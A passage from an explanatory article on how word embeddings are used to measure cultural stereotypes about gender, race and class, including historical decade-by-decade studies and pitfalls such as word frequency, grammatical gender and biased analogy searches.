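Joseph and Morgan also checked individual beliefs. To test the age of *boy*, for example, they took the identities that respondents clearly considered younger or older than a boy and counted how many the embedding put on the correct side. For their own survey, average accuracy was 74.9% using the best combination of embedding, seed words and formula for each dimension. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was nearly perfect for identities at the extremes of a scale and much more erratic in the middle. On the dimension for Black, the embedding ranked *thug* and *criminal* correctly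 against every identity they could test, but did worse with *liberal*. They suggest it may be safest to study only the most extreme results.

### Size, danger and other properties

A larger set of scales comes from psychology. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, ran 52 experiments, each with one category and one property, such as animals and size. In each experiment, 25 people rated the items, usually about 50, on that property. The team built each direction from a few opposites, such as *large*, *big* and *huge* against *small*, *little* and *tiny*, and projected the items' GloVe vectors onto it.

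The median correlation was 0.47, but the range was very wide.

| Property | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.70 (animals) | 0.94 (first names) |
| Danger | 0.38 (sports) | 0.79 (weather) |
| Size | 0.14 (cities) | 0.70 (mythical creatures) |
| Wealth | 0.37 (clothes) | 0.53 (first names and professions) |
| Cost | −0.16 (cities) | 0.02 (US states) |

Disagreement among the raters cannot explain most of the failures. When the team split the raters for each experiment into two halves, the median correlation between the halves was 0.94. Adjusting for the remaining disagreement raised the median match with the embedding only to 0.52. A few extreme items, such as whales and mice, do not account for the successes. In the 32 experiments with clearly significant results, the median correlation was 0.61, and it was still 0.47 after the ten most extreme items were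 removed.

The experiments also support subtracting one end of each scale from the other. Projecting items onto only one end, such as the average of *large*, *big* and *huge*, lowered the median correlation to 0.06.

The projections for animals matched ratings of size at 0.67 but ratings of weight at only 0.07, even though large animals are generally heavy. This may be because *heavy* and *light*, the natural words for weight, have several other common uses. *Light* can refer to lamps, colours or meals, and all of these uses affect its vector.

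### Why gender reads better than race

*Black* and *white* have the same problem, because they name colours as well as races. A direction from one to the other reflects how the words are used for paint, clothing and snow as well as for people. *He* and *she* have no second meaning of this kind, and English has many other pairs that differ mainly in gender, such as *mother* and *father*. Kozlowski and colleagues began with only seven pairs for race, and were left with five because the Google Books text was all in lower case.

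The source of the text also matters. Race correlated with the survey at .75 in Google News, better than class did in any of the three embeddings. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that news and web pages may contain more racial associations than Google Books, which includes many technical reports and scientific publications. News writers probably also use *black* and *white* more often to describe people than colors. The team left race out of their historical study because the result for books was weak.

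A more general reason is that some ratings vary little from one item to the next. Suppose a word's projection equals its true association plus some random noise, and ignore any noise in the survey. The expected correlation between projections and ratings is then:

r = √( V / (V + N) )

Here V is the variance of the true associations among the rated words, and N is the variance of the noise. If V is 4 and N is 1, the correlation is 0.89. If the true associations are spread a quarter as widely, V falls to 0.25 and the correlation falls to 0.45, even though the embedding and the method haven't changed.

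In Joseph and Morgan's data, embeddings matched people's ratings better on dimensions where the average ratings varied more, with a correlation of 0.91. Kozlowski's team had seen a similar pattern in the 1958 ratings, where students put most words near the middle of the rounded-to-angular scale and the embedding matched that scale relatively poorly.

Race varied little in Joseph and Morgan's survey partly because of the questions. Respondents estimated what percentage of each identity was Black, and the highest average was 47.3%, for criminals, while gender ratings could run from "always male" to "always female". The researchers also skipped the race question for *black*, *white*, *Asian* and similar words, because asking what share of white people are white confused respondents in a pilot test. They skipped the gender question for words such as *man* and *woman*, but kept it for *mother*,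 *son* and the other family words. The race scale therefore lost the words that name a race, but the gender scale still had several words at its extremes that are gendered by definition. Joseph and Morgan say that a list of strongly racialised but gender-neutral identities might reverse the result.

Some of gender's advantage therefore comes from vocabulary. Placing *Mary* and *John* at opposite ends of a gender scale requires knowing English names, but not stereotypes. The advantage remains without such words, since Grand's team found correlations of 0.92 for professions and 0.81 for clothes. But a high score for gender on a mixed list overstates how well the method measures stereotypes.

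### What a match confirms

In all these studies, researchers chose the rating scales. Someone who has never thought of steak in racial terms still has to place it somewhere between white and African American. A good match therefore confirms a concept the researchers specified, but gives no information about concepts not on the questionnaire.

Two of the teams tried to find out whether their scales mattered to people. Grand and colleagues asked 50 people how likely they were to describe animals, for example, as large or small. They used the answers and their own judgment to choose among 153 possible pairings of category and property. Joseph and Morgan asked 402 people questions such as which of four identities is most likely to be seen with a mother. The dimensions that best predicted these choices tended to be those whose ratings varied widely, which embeddings also match best. Embeddings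 therefore seem to do well on distinctions that people use when they label each other. But both teams could only rank the importance of the seventeen properties or dimensions they had already listed.

Results can still be surprising when the scales are specified. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* (Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of 20 social groups by Benedek Kurdi and colleagues. A leading theory of stereotypes predicted that groups seen as warm would not also tend to be seen as competent, but both the embedding and IATs showed a positive relationship between warmth and competence. Because "friendly" and "smart" are both compliments, a general tendency to view some groups favourably could produce this result on both measures.

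A poor match does not show that a concept is missing from an embedding. Grand's team could not recover the cost of clothes using opposite words, but Erk and Apidianaki's correction with human ratings put most pairs of garments in the right order, so the vectors did contain information about cost.

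## What do embeddings of old books show about past stereotypes?

Researchers can't survey the readers of 1910 about which jobs they thought suited women, but many of their books survive. To study past stereotypes, researchers train a separate word embedding on text from each decade, make the same measurement in each one and compare the results. For example, the score of *opera* along a direction from *poor* to *rich* differs between the 1900s model and the 1990s model.

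### Why each decade gets its own model

Analysts compare scores across decades rather than the vectors themselves, because the axes of two separately trained models do not line up. Word2vec's training depends only on the dot products between vectors, and rotating all the vectors together leaves those products unchanged. Training therefore does not determine a particular orientation, and the one each model ends up with depends on its random starting values.

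Suppose *rich* is (0.8, 0.6) and *opera* is (0.6, 0.8), which gives them a cosine of 0.96. After a quarter turn they become (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and their cosine is still 0.96. But the cosine between the old and new vectors for *rich* is 0, which would normally suggest two unrelated words. A projection stays the same after the turn because the seed words rotate along with the word being measured.

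Shorter periods make it possible to date a change more precisely but leave less text for each model. *Quantification of Gender Bias and Sentiment Toward Political Leaders Over 20 Years* used three-year blocks of a Kenyan newspaper, the *Daily Nation*, from 1998 to 2019, with one-year models as a check. Kozlowski and colleagues used whole decades of Google Books. To estimate the error in their measurements, they split the text into 20 parts, trained a model on each and measured how much the results varied.

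### Occupations and the census

The best-known historical study is *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, by Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018). They used nine existing embeddings, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, trained on Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English (COHA), a smaller collection with a steady balance of genres. They measured whether each occupation's vector was closer to the average of the female words or the male words, and compared the result with the census share of women in that job.

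In a modern embedding trained on Google News, the 2015 census figures accounted for about half of the variation in the gender scores (an r-squared of 0.499). The fit was weaker in the historical models, with an r-squared as low as 0.123, though still statistically significant in every decade. In each decade, even occupations with equal numbers of men and women also lay closer to the male words.

Comparisons over time also work only if a given score means roughly the same thing in 1920 as in 1980. Garg and colleagues fitted one line to all the decades together and got an r-squared of 0.236. Letting the line shift from decade to decade raised this only to 0.298, so the scale seems fairly stable. On average, the occupations moved steadily closer to neutral between the 1950s and the 1990s, as more women entered them. The averages match the census much better than the scores for individual occupations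 do, so the method is safer for studying general trends than for tracing the history of one occupation.

Stereotypes about jobs largely match the facts, so Garg and colleagues tried to separate the two using ratings of how strongly people associate each occupation with men or women. They removed from both the ratings and the embedding scores whatever the census figures could predict, and what remained of the two correlated at 0.811. When people rated a job as more feminine than its workforce would predict, its embedding score was generally more feminine than predicted too. This is good evidence that embeddings contain stereotypes beyond the facts, but it comes from modern news and modern raters.

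For ethnic groups, the team used lists of 20 surnames. The match with census figures for 2010 was weaker, with an r-squared of 0.279 for Hispanic names and only 0.065 for Asian names. The occupations closest to the Hispanic names included *housekeeper*, *janitor* and *mechanic*, and those closest to the Asian names included *professor*, *physicist* and *chemist*. The team excluded *smith*, the top occupation for White names, from the statistics because it is also a common surname.

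The method could not cover Black Americans because the same procedure gave almost identical lists of names for Black and White Americans, and most people with those names were White.

### Dating a change in stereotypes

Garg and colleagues also scored a long list of adjectives in each decade, then correlated every decade's scores with every other's. Neighbouring decades usually had similar scores, but the gender scores changed sharply between the 1960s and 1970s, more than between any other two adjacent decades, which the team links to the women's movement. The scores for Asian surnames changed sharply twice. The first change came between the 1950s and 1960s, and the team connects it with the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1965 and the rise in Asian immigration that followed. The second came between the 1970s and 1980s, when a second generation of Asian Americans was growing up.

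The top five adjectives in three of the decades give an idea of what changed.

| Group | 1910 | 1950 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | charming, placid, delicate, passionate, sweet | delicate, sweet, charming, transparent, placid | maternal, morbid, artificial, physical, caring |
| Asian surnames, compared with White surnames | irresponsible, envious, barbaric, aggressive, transparent | disorganized, outrageous, pompous, unstable, effeminate | inhibited, passive, dissolute, haughty, complacent |

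Some of these words fit familiar stereotypes, but others, such as *morbid* and *transparent*, are hard to explain. Garg and colleagues warn against reading much into single words. *Hysterical* was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 but outside the top 100 in 1990, which fits the word's history as a diagnosis. Yet in the Google News embedding, it is still more strongly associated with women than *emotional* is.

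"Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes" tests its adjective scores against old surveys where possible. In 1933, 1951 and 1969, psychologists asked Princeton undergraduates which traits they associated with various nationalities. For Chinese people, the students' answers accounted for 15% of the variation in the embedding scores. Changes in the answers between 1933 and 1969 accounted for 47% of the variation in how the scores changed, though few traits had figures for both years. For gender, ratings of 230 adjectives from 1977 and 1990 had a statistically significant but weak correlation with the embeddings of those decades, with an r-squared as low as 0.095.

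The breaks are better established than their explanations. Because each model is trained on a whole decade of books, researchers cannot use it to separate the effect of a law passed in 1965 from that of anything else that happened in the 1960s. The subject matter of books may also have changed. Most of the names on the Asian list are Chinese. Presumably many of the people with those names in books from 1910 were in China, and more of those in books from 1990 were Americans. This shift could change the adjectives even if opinions of each group stayed the same. Garg and colleagues describe this part of their work as exploratory and do not claim to have identified causes.

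Training embeddings on shorter periods makes it easier to link changes in stereotypes to events. In models trained on three-year blocks of the *New York Times* from 1988 to 2005, words for Islam were always closer to words like *terror* and *bomb* than words for Christianity were. The gap widened after the World Trade Center bombing in 1993 and again after September 11, 2001. Two increases that each follow a related event are more convincing evidence of a link than a single change somewhere between two decades.

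### What class meant, 1900 to 1999

Kozlowski and colleagues studied the relations between concepts using seven directions. Five represent parts of class in sociological theory: affluence, employment (owner or worker), status, education and cultivation (refined taste). The other two represent morality and gender. They left out race because its measurements in Google Books had matched their survey poorly. They consulted five thesauruses for seed words, including editions from 1903 and 1912, so that the seed words for the early models would include period words such as *luxuriant* and *penurious*.

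Most of the angles between the seven directions hardly changed over the century. Cultivation, morality and education stayed close together. Status and affluence were moderately related to that group, and employment was nearly at a right angle to it. Owners were slightly closer to the immoral end than workers were. The team concludes that Americans' basic understanding of class survived huge changes in the economy.

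The seed words may explain some of this stability. Largely the same words define each direction in every decade, so any overlap in meaning between two lists would keep the angle between their directions stable, whatever people thought about class. Some of the relations are also weak. In one of the paper's illustrations, the status and cultivation directions are 85.5 degrees apart, which is within the range expected for two random directions.

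Changes are harder to explain this way, and there was one large change. In the 1900s, education was only weakly related to affluence. By the 1990s it was closer to affluence than any of the other directions were. To find out whether education had simply come to seem more refined, the team fitted an equation to the 50,000 most common words in each decade:

affluence score = a + b × cultivation score + c × education score

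The number *c* shows how much more strongly a word tends to be associated with wealth if it is more associated with education but no more associated with cultivation. In the first half of the century, *c* was slightly negative. The researchers relate this to the economist Thorstein Veblen's observation that an education could imply having to work for a living, when the rich lived on income from property. By the 1990s *c* was strongly positive, so education had become a sign of wealth independent of cultivation. The timing surprised the researchers because sociologists were then increasingly arguing that education pays because it gives people cultivated tastes. The researchers had chosen the concepts in advance, but that choice did not determine how the concepts would be related.

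Affluence leaned slightly feminine in the books, which sociologists would not expect, because men earned and owned more than women throughout the century. Kozlowski and colleagues explain the feminine lean with Veblen's account of "vicarious consumption", in which rich men displayed their wealth through the clothes and leisure of their wives and daughters. In the 1900s model, the ten nouns at the richest end of the affluence direction included *fragrance*, *perfume*, *jewels* and *gems*, all strongly feminine.

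The seed words may also have contributed. The affluence list includes *priceless*, which writers use far more often for jewels than for railway shares. A list based on income and property might produce a different result. Veblen's explanation may still be right, but this direction probably measures luxury as well as wealth.

Individual words moved much more than the directions did. Word scores in one decade usually correlated above 0.9 with those in the next, but only between 0.6 and 0.7 with those at the other end of the century. The words nearest the owner end of the employment direction included *lords*, *earl* and *bishop* in the early models, and *speculator* and *mogul* in later ones. At the worker end, *soldier* and *muscle* were replaced by *retirement* and *qualified*. *Patient* and *expectancy* also became strongly associated with workers. The team admits that it has no good explanation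 for this, and says that it could invent one but that such stories are easy to find after the fact.

### Two centuries of stereotypes about groups

Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022), in *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings*, studied 14 groups, such as rich and poor or Irish and White. For each group, they ranked a standard list of about 600 traits by how much closer each trait was to that group's words than to a comparison group's. They repeated this for all 20 decades from 1800 to 1999. This method is less restrictive than a WEAT with a few chosen attributes because they did not pick traits separately for each group, though they still fixed the groups and the list of possible traits in advance.

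On average, only 34% of a group's ten closest traits were still in its top ten a decade later. Yet for nine of the 14 groups, there was no significant trend in how positive or negative people rated the traits. The traits became more negative for fat people, Native Americans, Asians and the young. Those for fat people, for example, went from *merry* and *generous* in the early nineteenth century to *negligent* and *immature* by 1950. Only the traits for the poor became less negative, although *helpless* was at the top of their list in every decade.

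In the Princeton surveys, by contrast, the share of students who called Black Americans lazy fell from 75% in 1933 to 11% in the 2000s. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that students became less willing to admit to stereotypes, and that books may preserve associations people no longer state openly. The surveys and the embeddings could both be accurate but measure different things.

The turnover in traits may be partly noise, since if the scores contain random error, traits near the bottom of a top-ten list will swap places with those just below it even when nothing has changed. The full lists were much steadier. Scores for all the traits in 1800 had an average correlation of 0.82 with those in 1810 and 0.52 with those in 1990. Scores changed more for racial and national groups than for groups based on gender, age, weight or class.

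The words for opposed groups also became more alike. The trait scores for men and women correlated at 0.74 in 1800 and 0.94 in 1990. For Black and White people, the correlation fell from 0.60 in 1800 to 0.42 in 1900, then rose to 0.73 in 1990. Greater similarity doesn't necessarily mean the groups became more equal, because two groups' vectors also move closer together when writers mention both groups in the same sentence. The trend was less consistent when the team repeated the analysis with COHA.

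A related study followed stereotypes of 72 groups from 1900 to 2015 in several kinds of text. Kellogg Insight's *How Have Social Stereotypes Changed over the Last Century?* (2023) reports that the words changed considerably but their underlying meaning changed much less. For example, the typical stereotype of Black Americans went from *lazy* to *helpless*, both of which imply incompetence. Stereotypes about bodies, such as those of fat or disabled people, changed less than stereotypes about race, age or sexuality. Stereotypes also tended to change more for groups that writers mentioned more often.

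Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler (2024), in *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text*, asked whether society as a whole had become kinder. Averaging across 58 stigmatised groups, they found almost no change from 1900 to 2000, with a very slight shift toward more negative traits. Thirty-three of the groups were also stable individually. Some of these kept nearly the same traits. Mute people, for example, were associated with *silent*, *listless* and *dull* in both 1900 and 2000. For other stable groups, new negative traits replaced old ones, as when *incompetent* and *unethical* entered the top ten traits for criminals and *vindictive* and *heartless* dropped out.

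Stereotypes of the other 25 groups changed, and the paper proposes that society keeps its overall level of negativity by moving it from one group to another. The paper's own estimates do not support this well. Stereotypes became more negative for all 25 groups and did not clearly improve for any of the 58, so the estimates do not clearly show any group losing the negativity that others supposedly gained.

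Some of the change also seems not to come from attitudes. The steepest decline was for people with HIV, whose traits in 1900 included *spiritual*, *artistic* and *efficient*. Nobody had identified the virus in 1900, so the words standing for the group must have meant something else. In 2000, *suave* is among the ten closest traits for 16 of the 58 groups, including blind people, gangs, labourers and Muslims, but in 1900 it is in the top ten for none of them. It is unlikely that American writers came to see all these people as suave. The researchers checked that changes in the meaning and frequency of the group labels did not explain the overall stability, but the frequency of the trait words could also affect the rankings. The average may still be reliable, because the result held in COHA, but the lists for individual groups need caution.

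### Gender and schooling

Several studies have found that gender associations in print weakened over time. *Stereotypical Gender Associations*, by Jones, measured them in English-language books for every decade from 1800 to 2000. Career and science became less masculine, and family and the arts became less feminine, though none of these associations disappeared. Garg and colleagues found that words such as *intelligent* and *logical* have moved slightly toward women since the 1960s. At that rate, they would have become neutral a little after 2020. Words about appearance showed no significant trend.

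Education is a good test of whether stereotypes follow social facts, because women in the United States caught up with men and then overtook them. Boutyline, Arseniev-Koehler and Cornell (2023), in *School, Studying, and Smarts*, analysed 200 million words of American print media from 1930 to 2009. School and studying took on more feminine associations, as the facts would suggest, but both intelligence and unintelligence took on more masculine ones. Stereotypes about behaviour and social skills barely changed.

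The change in who does well at school therefore did not make cleverness seem more feminine. One reading is that people came to attribute women's success to effort and men's to talent. *学校，勉強，知性* (Morikawa, 2025), a Japanese review of the study, discusses it alongside the sociologist Cecilia Ridgeway's argument that gender hierarchies last because cultural beliefs change more slowly than social conditions, so people interpret new conditions through old assumptions about who is more competent.

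The finding on intelligence seems to conflict with that of Garg and colleagues. But the two studies used different texts, periods and word lists, and the shift Garg and colleagues found was small. A claim that books came to portray women as more intelligent, or less, would need to hold across several word lists and sources.

### Comparing countries

The same approach works across places as well as periods. Napp (2023), in *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed*, translated three WEATs into dozens of languages. The tests measure how strongly embeddings associate men with career and women with family, men with mathematics and women with the liberal arts, and men with science and women with the arts. Napp applied them to embeddings trained on Wikipedia and on web pages, and assigned each language to the country whose residents contribute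 most to its Wikipedia.

Stereotypes tended to be stronger in richer countries. Across 63 countries, the combined score correlated at 0.54 with national income per person and 0.67 with an index of individualism. When both were in the same equation, only individualism still predicted the score. In the American web text, nearly every career word was closer to the male words and nearly every family word was closer to the female words. In the text for Bangladesh, both sets were roughly balanced between male and female words, and the overall score was −0.003, compared with 0.042 for the United States.

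Napp relates this to the "gender equality paradox", the finding that men and women differ more in personality, values and choice of occupation in richer and more equal countries. Stronger stereotypes could cause those differences or result from them. The measurements also have weaknesses. Scores from Wikipedia and from web pages correlated at only 0.59 for the same languages. Translated words may not have the same range of meanings, and languages with less text online give noisier vectors, which can hide a stereotype that people hold.

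Crawfurd, Saintis-Miller and Todd (2024), in *Sexist textbooks*, analysed 1,255 English-language school textbooks from 34 countries, so they did not need to translate their word lists. Women and girls appeared less often than men and boys in 28 of the countries, and the imbalance tended to be smaller in richer countries. Books from South Asia, including Bangladesh, had especially few female characters, somewhat stronger stereotypes and a weaker link between women and work.

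The two studies count different things. A textbook could mention women as often as men and still show most of them doing housework, and Crawfurd and colleagues found that stereotypes were common in richer countries too. Their corpus also consists mostly of books published by governments, while Napp's consists of text that people wrote online. But the results for Bangladesh conflict directly enough that ranking countries by the strength of their stereotypes seems premature.

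### Whose views are in the books?

Published books are a poor sample of public opinion. Google Books contains perhaps 4% to 6% of all books ever published. It gives an unread book the same weight as a bestseller, and its mix of fiction, science and technical writing has changed over the years. In both studies, Charlesworth's team repeated the analysis with COHA, which guards against the changing mix but doesn't address who got published.

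The researchers accept much of this. Kozlowski and colleagues limit their conclusions to the "literary public", a fairly elite group whose ideas about class spread widely but may differ from those of poorer Americans, so the results on poverty come mainly from people who were not poor. Charlesworth and colleagues describe their findings as the stereotypes dominant in published English. They add that books take years to reach print, that some are reprints, and that a book from 1980 may describe how people thought in 1800. All three would make attitudes appear to change more slowly in books than in life, which matters because the study's main finding is stability.

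Garg and colleagues concede that text from 1910 may not fully reflect popular attitudes at the time. They use the match with the census to check that the embeddings contain something real, but note that census figures do not fully capture stereotypes even today. The check also covers only occupations.

The gap is widest for Black Americans, who are central to any history of American stereotypes. Garg used surnames to identify groups, which did not work for Black Americans, and Kozlowski's team dropped race. Charlesworth's studies include Black Americans through lists of group labels, but the word *black* has the same vector whether it refers to the colour or the people. The team reports that removing any one label made little difference. Other researchers have avoided the problem by tracking a phrase instead of a group. Durrheim and colleagues describe Emma Rodman's study of *New York Times*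 articles with "equality" in the headline. The vectors for *social* and *equality* moved apart between 1855 and 1955, as writers stopped using "social equality" as a euphemism in discussions of racial segregation. This result is narrow, but a historian can look up how the phrase was used in the articles.

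## When does a reading measure something other than culture?

A reading can change with how often a word appears, how a language's grammar works or how the software searches for an answer, even when writers' associations stay the same. The clearest case is a measure of racial prejudice that agreed with psychological tests but depended heavily on how common certain names were.

### Prejudice or name frequency?

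van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, used tweets to estimate anti-Black prejudice in different parts of the United States. They collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 metropolitan areas. Most areas had too few tweets to train a good embedding alone, so the team trained one word2vec model on a sample from every area, then continued training a copy of it on 500,000 tweets from each. On each copy they ran WEAT with the names and the pleasant and unpleasant words that Caliskan and colleagues had used. A higher score means that African American names lean further toward the unpleasant words, compared with European American names.

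The team compared the scores with five other measures. Implicit bias is an area's average result on the IAT, and explicit bias is how much more warmly people said they felt toward European Americans than African Americans. Racial resentment and opposition to affirmative action come from surveys of white residents. The fifth measure is residential segregation. The table shows the strength of each relationship under different controls, and an asterisk marks statistical significance.

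| Controls | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23* | 0.23* | −0.19* | −0.23* | −0.19* |
| Standard | 0.22* | 0.14* | −0.10* | −0.18* | −0.12* |
| Black share of population | 0.12* | 0.16* | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Relative frequency of Black names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

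The correlation with implicit bias hardly changed when the team applied the standard controls for poverty, population, density, education, rural households and region. But it fell to a non-significant 0.06 when they controlled for one other variable, the share of all name mentions that were of Black names.

Three of the five raw correlations had the wrong sign, which was already a reason for caution. For example, areas where white residents expressed more racial resentment scored as less prejudiced. A researcher with only the IAT results would have missed this.

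People use positive words more often than negative ones. Embeddings tend to group words of similar frequency, so rare words end up closer to negative words and common words closer to positive ones. Black names are rare on Twitter in areas where few Black people live, and the Black share of an area's population accounted for more than half of the variation in how common the names were. In those areas, the names' vectors therefore lie closer to negative words, regardless of what people write about anyone with those names.

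This may also explain the mixed signs, although van Loon and colleagues do not test it. The implicit and explicit measures average everyone who took the test, including Black respondents. If Black respondents show less bias against Black people, areas with few Black residents will have higher average bias for that reason alone. The resentment and affirmative action measures include only white people, whose resentment may be higher where more Black people live.

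van Loon and colleagues conclude that name frequency explains all five correlations, but the evidence is weaker for segregation. Its coefficient is −0.12 under every set of controls and only loses statistical significance. A non-significant result also can't prove that the tweets contain no prejudice. It does mean that the WEAT scores gave no clear information about these outcomes beyond what a count of names would give.

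A score can therefore correlate with the expected outcomes, hold up under standard controls and still measure something other than what the researcher named it for. This weakens the case that embeddings contain the concepts researchers specify, because much of the evidence is correlations with surveys and tests. It also casts some doubt on the original finding about African American names in web text, because those names may have been rarer than the European American ones.

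### Changing only how often a word appears

Word frequency alone can produce a reading of gender bias, even in meaningless text. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) moved every word in the English Wikipedia to a random position. Each word kept its frequency but lost its contexts, so no word was associated with men or women any longer. In embeddings trained on the shuffled text, common words still leaned masculine, and the lean grew with frequency. With GloVe, rare words leaned feminine. The researchers attribute this to the different frequencies of the gendered words themselves, as *he* appears 11.8 million times in the corpus and *she* 3.5 million.

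Cosine similarity can make a neutral word look gendered because it divides the dot product by the vectors' lengths, and a vector's length depends partly on how common its word is. Suppose *door* has the same dot product, 2, with *he* and *she*. If the vector for *door* has length 1, *he* length 5 and *she* length 4, the cosines are 0.4 and 0.5, so *door* appears to lean feminine. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved that when vectors reproduce the co-occurrence table exactly, WEAT scores such a word as neutral only if the two gendered words are equally common. They propose using the dot product with a gender direction instead, without dividing by the length of the word's vector. Trained embeddings don't reproduce the table exactly, and as the shuffled text showed, the lean can go either way.

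Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, found that word frequency affects the whole embedding space. The two main axes of variation in their embeddings closely followed frequency, in both ordinary and shuffled text. Similarity between words also depended on frequency in all 78 combinations of settings they tried. The strongest patterns in an embedding may therefore reflect word frequency rather than culture.

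The same team then randomly deleted sentences containing *he* until the word's count fell from about 12 million to 10,000, while *she* stayed almost as common as before. Because the deletions were random, *he* kept the same mix of contexts on average. The gender scores of more than 4,000 other words should therefore have stayed about the same, but many moved substantially.

The effect was strongest in GloVe, where common words moved toward whichever pronoun was more common, and rare words toward the rarer one. Once *he* was rare enough, *war* and *battle* scored as more feminine than *hostess*, and *lioness* scored as more masculine than *wrestler*. In word2vec, the change mainly affected very common words.

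The team got similar results for ethnicity, measured with *african* and *european*, and for affluence, measured with *rich* and *poor*. When they varied the count of *poor* by deleting or duplicating sentences, the affluence scores shifted much as the gender scores had. In the unaltered Wikipedia, *poor* is nearly twice as common as *rich*, so word frequency could affect even an affluence direction learned from the original text.

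In historical comparisons, if writers come to use *she* more often relative to *he*, occupations may seem to change their gender associations even though the stereotypes have not changed. A study of change over time should therefore report how often its seed words appear in each period.

### Grammatical gender

In many languages every noun has a gender, including nouns for objects. The word for "moon" is feminine in Spanish and masculine in German, and the word for "sun" is the reverse. Articles and adjectives agree with the noun, so feminine nouns appear near many of the same word forms as words for women. An embedding therefore tends to place the Spanish *luna* ("moon") toward the feminine end of a gender direction, whether or not Spanish speakers think of the moon as womanly.

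*Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (McCurdy and Serbetçi, 2020) compared this effect with a real stereotype, using film subtitles in four languages. In English and Dutch, WEAT reliably linked men with career and women with family. In German and Spanish the link was not statistically significant, with effect sizes of 0.85 and about 1.0. But in these two languages masculine nouns were closer to words for men, and feminine nouns to words for women, with an effect size of 1.9 in both. When the researchers compared only masculine nouns, the difference between career and family disappeared. A translated WEAT may therefore partly measure the grammatical gender of the nouns on its lists, which is a problem for comparing stereotypes between countries.

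One remedy is to reduce every word to its dictionary form before training, so that masculine and feminine articles become the same word. This nearly eliminated the grammatical effect, but it also weakened the career and family stereotype in English, where the researchers had also replaced *she* with *he*. The method can therefore remove some of the social information that a researcher wants to measure.

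Another approach leaves the text alone and separates two directions in the embedding. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, built a social gender direction, *d*, from pairs such as *hombre* ("man") and *mujer* ("woman"). They built a grammatical direction, *g*, from about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns. The two had a cosine of 0.389, an angle of about 67 degrees. With *g* scaled to length 1, they removed the overlap as follows:

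d_social = d − (d · g) × g

On the corrected direction, Spanish words for objects such as maps and spoons were close to zero. The masculine and feminine forms of an occupation were still on opposite sides of zero, but the feminine form was usually further from it, and Zhou and colleagues treat that asymmetry as gender bias. However, words for women are usually also grammatically feminine, so the overlap that Zhou and colleagues subtracted probably contained some social meaning.

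Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings*, applied the idea to hidden states in Spanish and French language models. For each language, they put nearly 6,000 nouns for inanimate things into neutral template sentences and also took sentences containing them from Wikipedia. The simplest way to find the grammatical direction, subtracting the average feminine noun from the average masculine one, worked best. Removing that direction reduced the gap between masculine and feminine nouns by 93% on average, while keeping 82% of the gap between pairs such as *actor* and *actriz* ("actress"). The classifier Zhou's team had used reduced the gap between nouns by only 44%.

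Xiao and Li recommend the template sentences, which removed slightly more grammatical gender in all six combinations of language and model, but the Wikipedia sentences gave a better overall balance in three of them. *Actor* and *actriz* refer to a man and a woman, so keeping them apart preserves the distinction between men and women. The 82% figure therefore doesn't show that the remaining direction measures stereotypes.

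### How software can manufacture a stereotype

Analogies made bias in embeddings famous, partly through the title of Bolukbasi's paper, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016). But the usual software cannot return any word that appears in the question. For "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", this excludes *doctor*, the one answer that would suggest no stereotype.

In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) removed the rule and ran the same queries on the Google News embedding.

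| Question | Usual answer | Answer without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| *man* is to *doctor* as *woman* is to … | *gynecologist* | *doctor* |
| *he* is to *doctor* as *she* is to … | *nurse* | *doctor* |
| *man* is to *computer programmer* as *woman* is to … | *homemaker* | *computer programmer* |

The new answers don't show that the embedding is free of stereotypes. Without the rule, accuracy on the standard analogy test falls from 74% to 21%, mostly because the search returns a word from the question, as in "man is to king as woman is to king". The step from *man* to *woman* is apparently too short to move most words closer to a different word, so the search would also miss many real gender differences. A projection avoids this problem because it measures how far *doctor* itself leans toward either end. Nissim and colleagues agree that embeddings contain human biases, but consider analogies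 a poor way to measure them.

Other settings affect the answer too. Bolukbasi's team also designed a different search formula and limited it to the 50,000 most common words. *Gynecologist* ranked 51,839th, so it just missed the cutoff. Nissim's team got *doctors*, *nurse*, *midwife* or *gynecologist* as the answer to the doctor question, depending on how they set this limit and a threshold for how similar two words must be.

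Researchers also choose which answers to report. According to Nissim and colleagues, a paper by Thomas Manzini and colleagues reported "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". Manzini's team had accidentally asked the reverse question, so the embedding had linked *caucasian* with *criminal* and *black* with *police*. They corrected the mistake in later versions. But when Nissim's team tried to reproduce the examples in the last version, one of the reported answers ranked, on average, more than 7,000 places down the list of candidate answers.

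The number of dimensions in an embedding can affect how biased a text seems. Bolukbasi's team measured a text's overall gender bias as the average absolute cosine between occupation words and a gender direction, and got 0.08 for Google News. In *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019) found that this measure falls as dimensions are added, and that it depended more on the number of dimensions than on the choice of text. Much of the fall is geometric, since the average absolute cosine for random vectors with *n* dimensions is about 0.8/√n, which is 0.11 for 50 dimensions and 0.05 for 300. The ranking of occupations was much steadier once vectors had at least 128 dimensions, so comparing words within one embedding is safer than comparing the overall bias of embeddings with different settings.

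### Correcting for frequency

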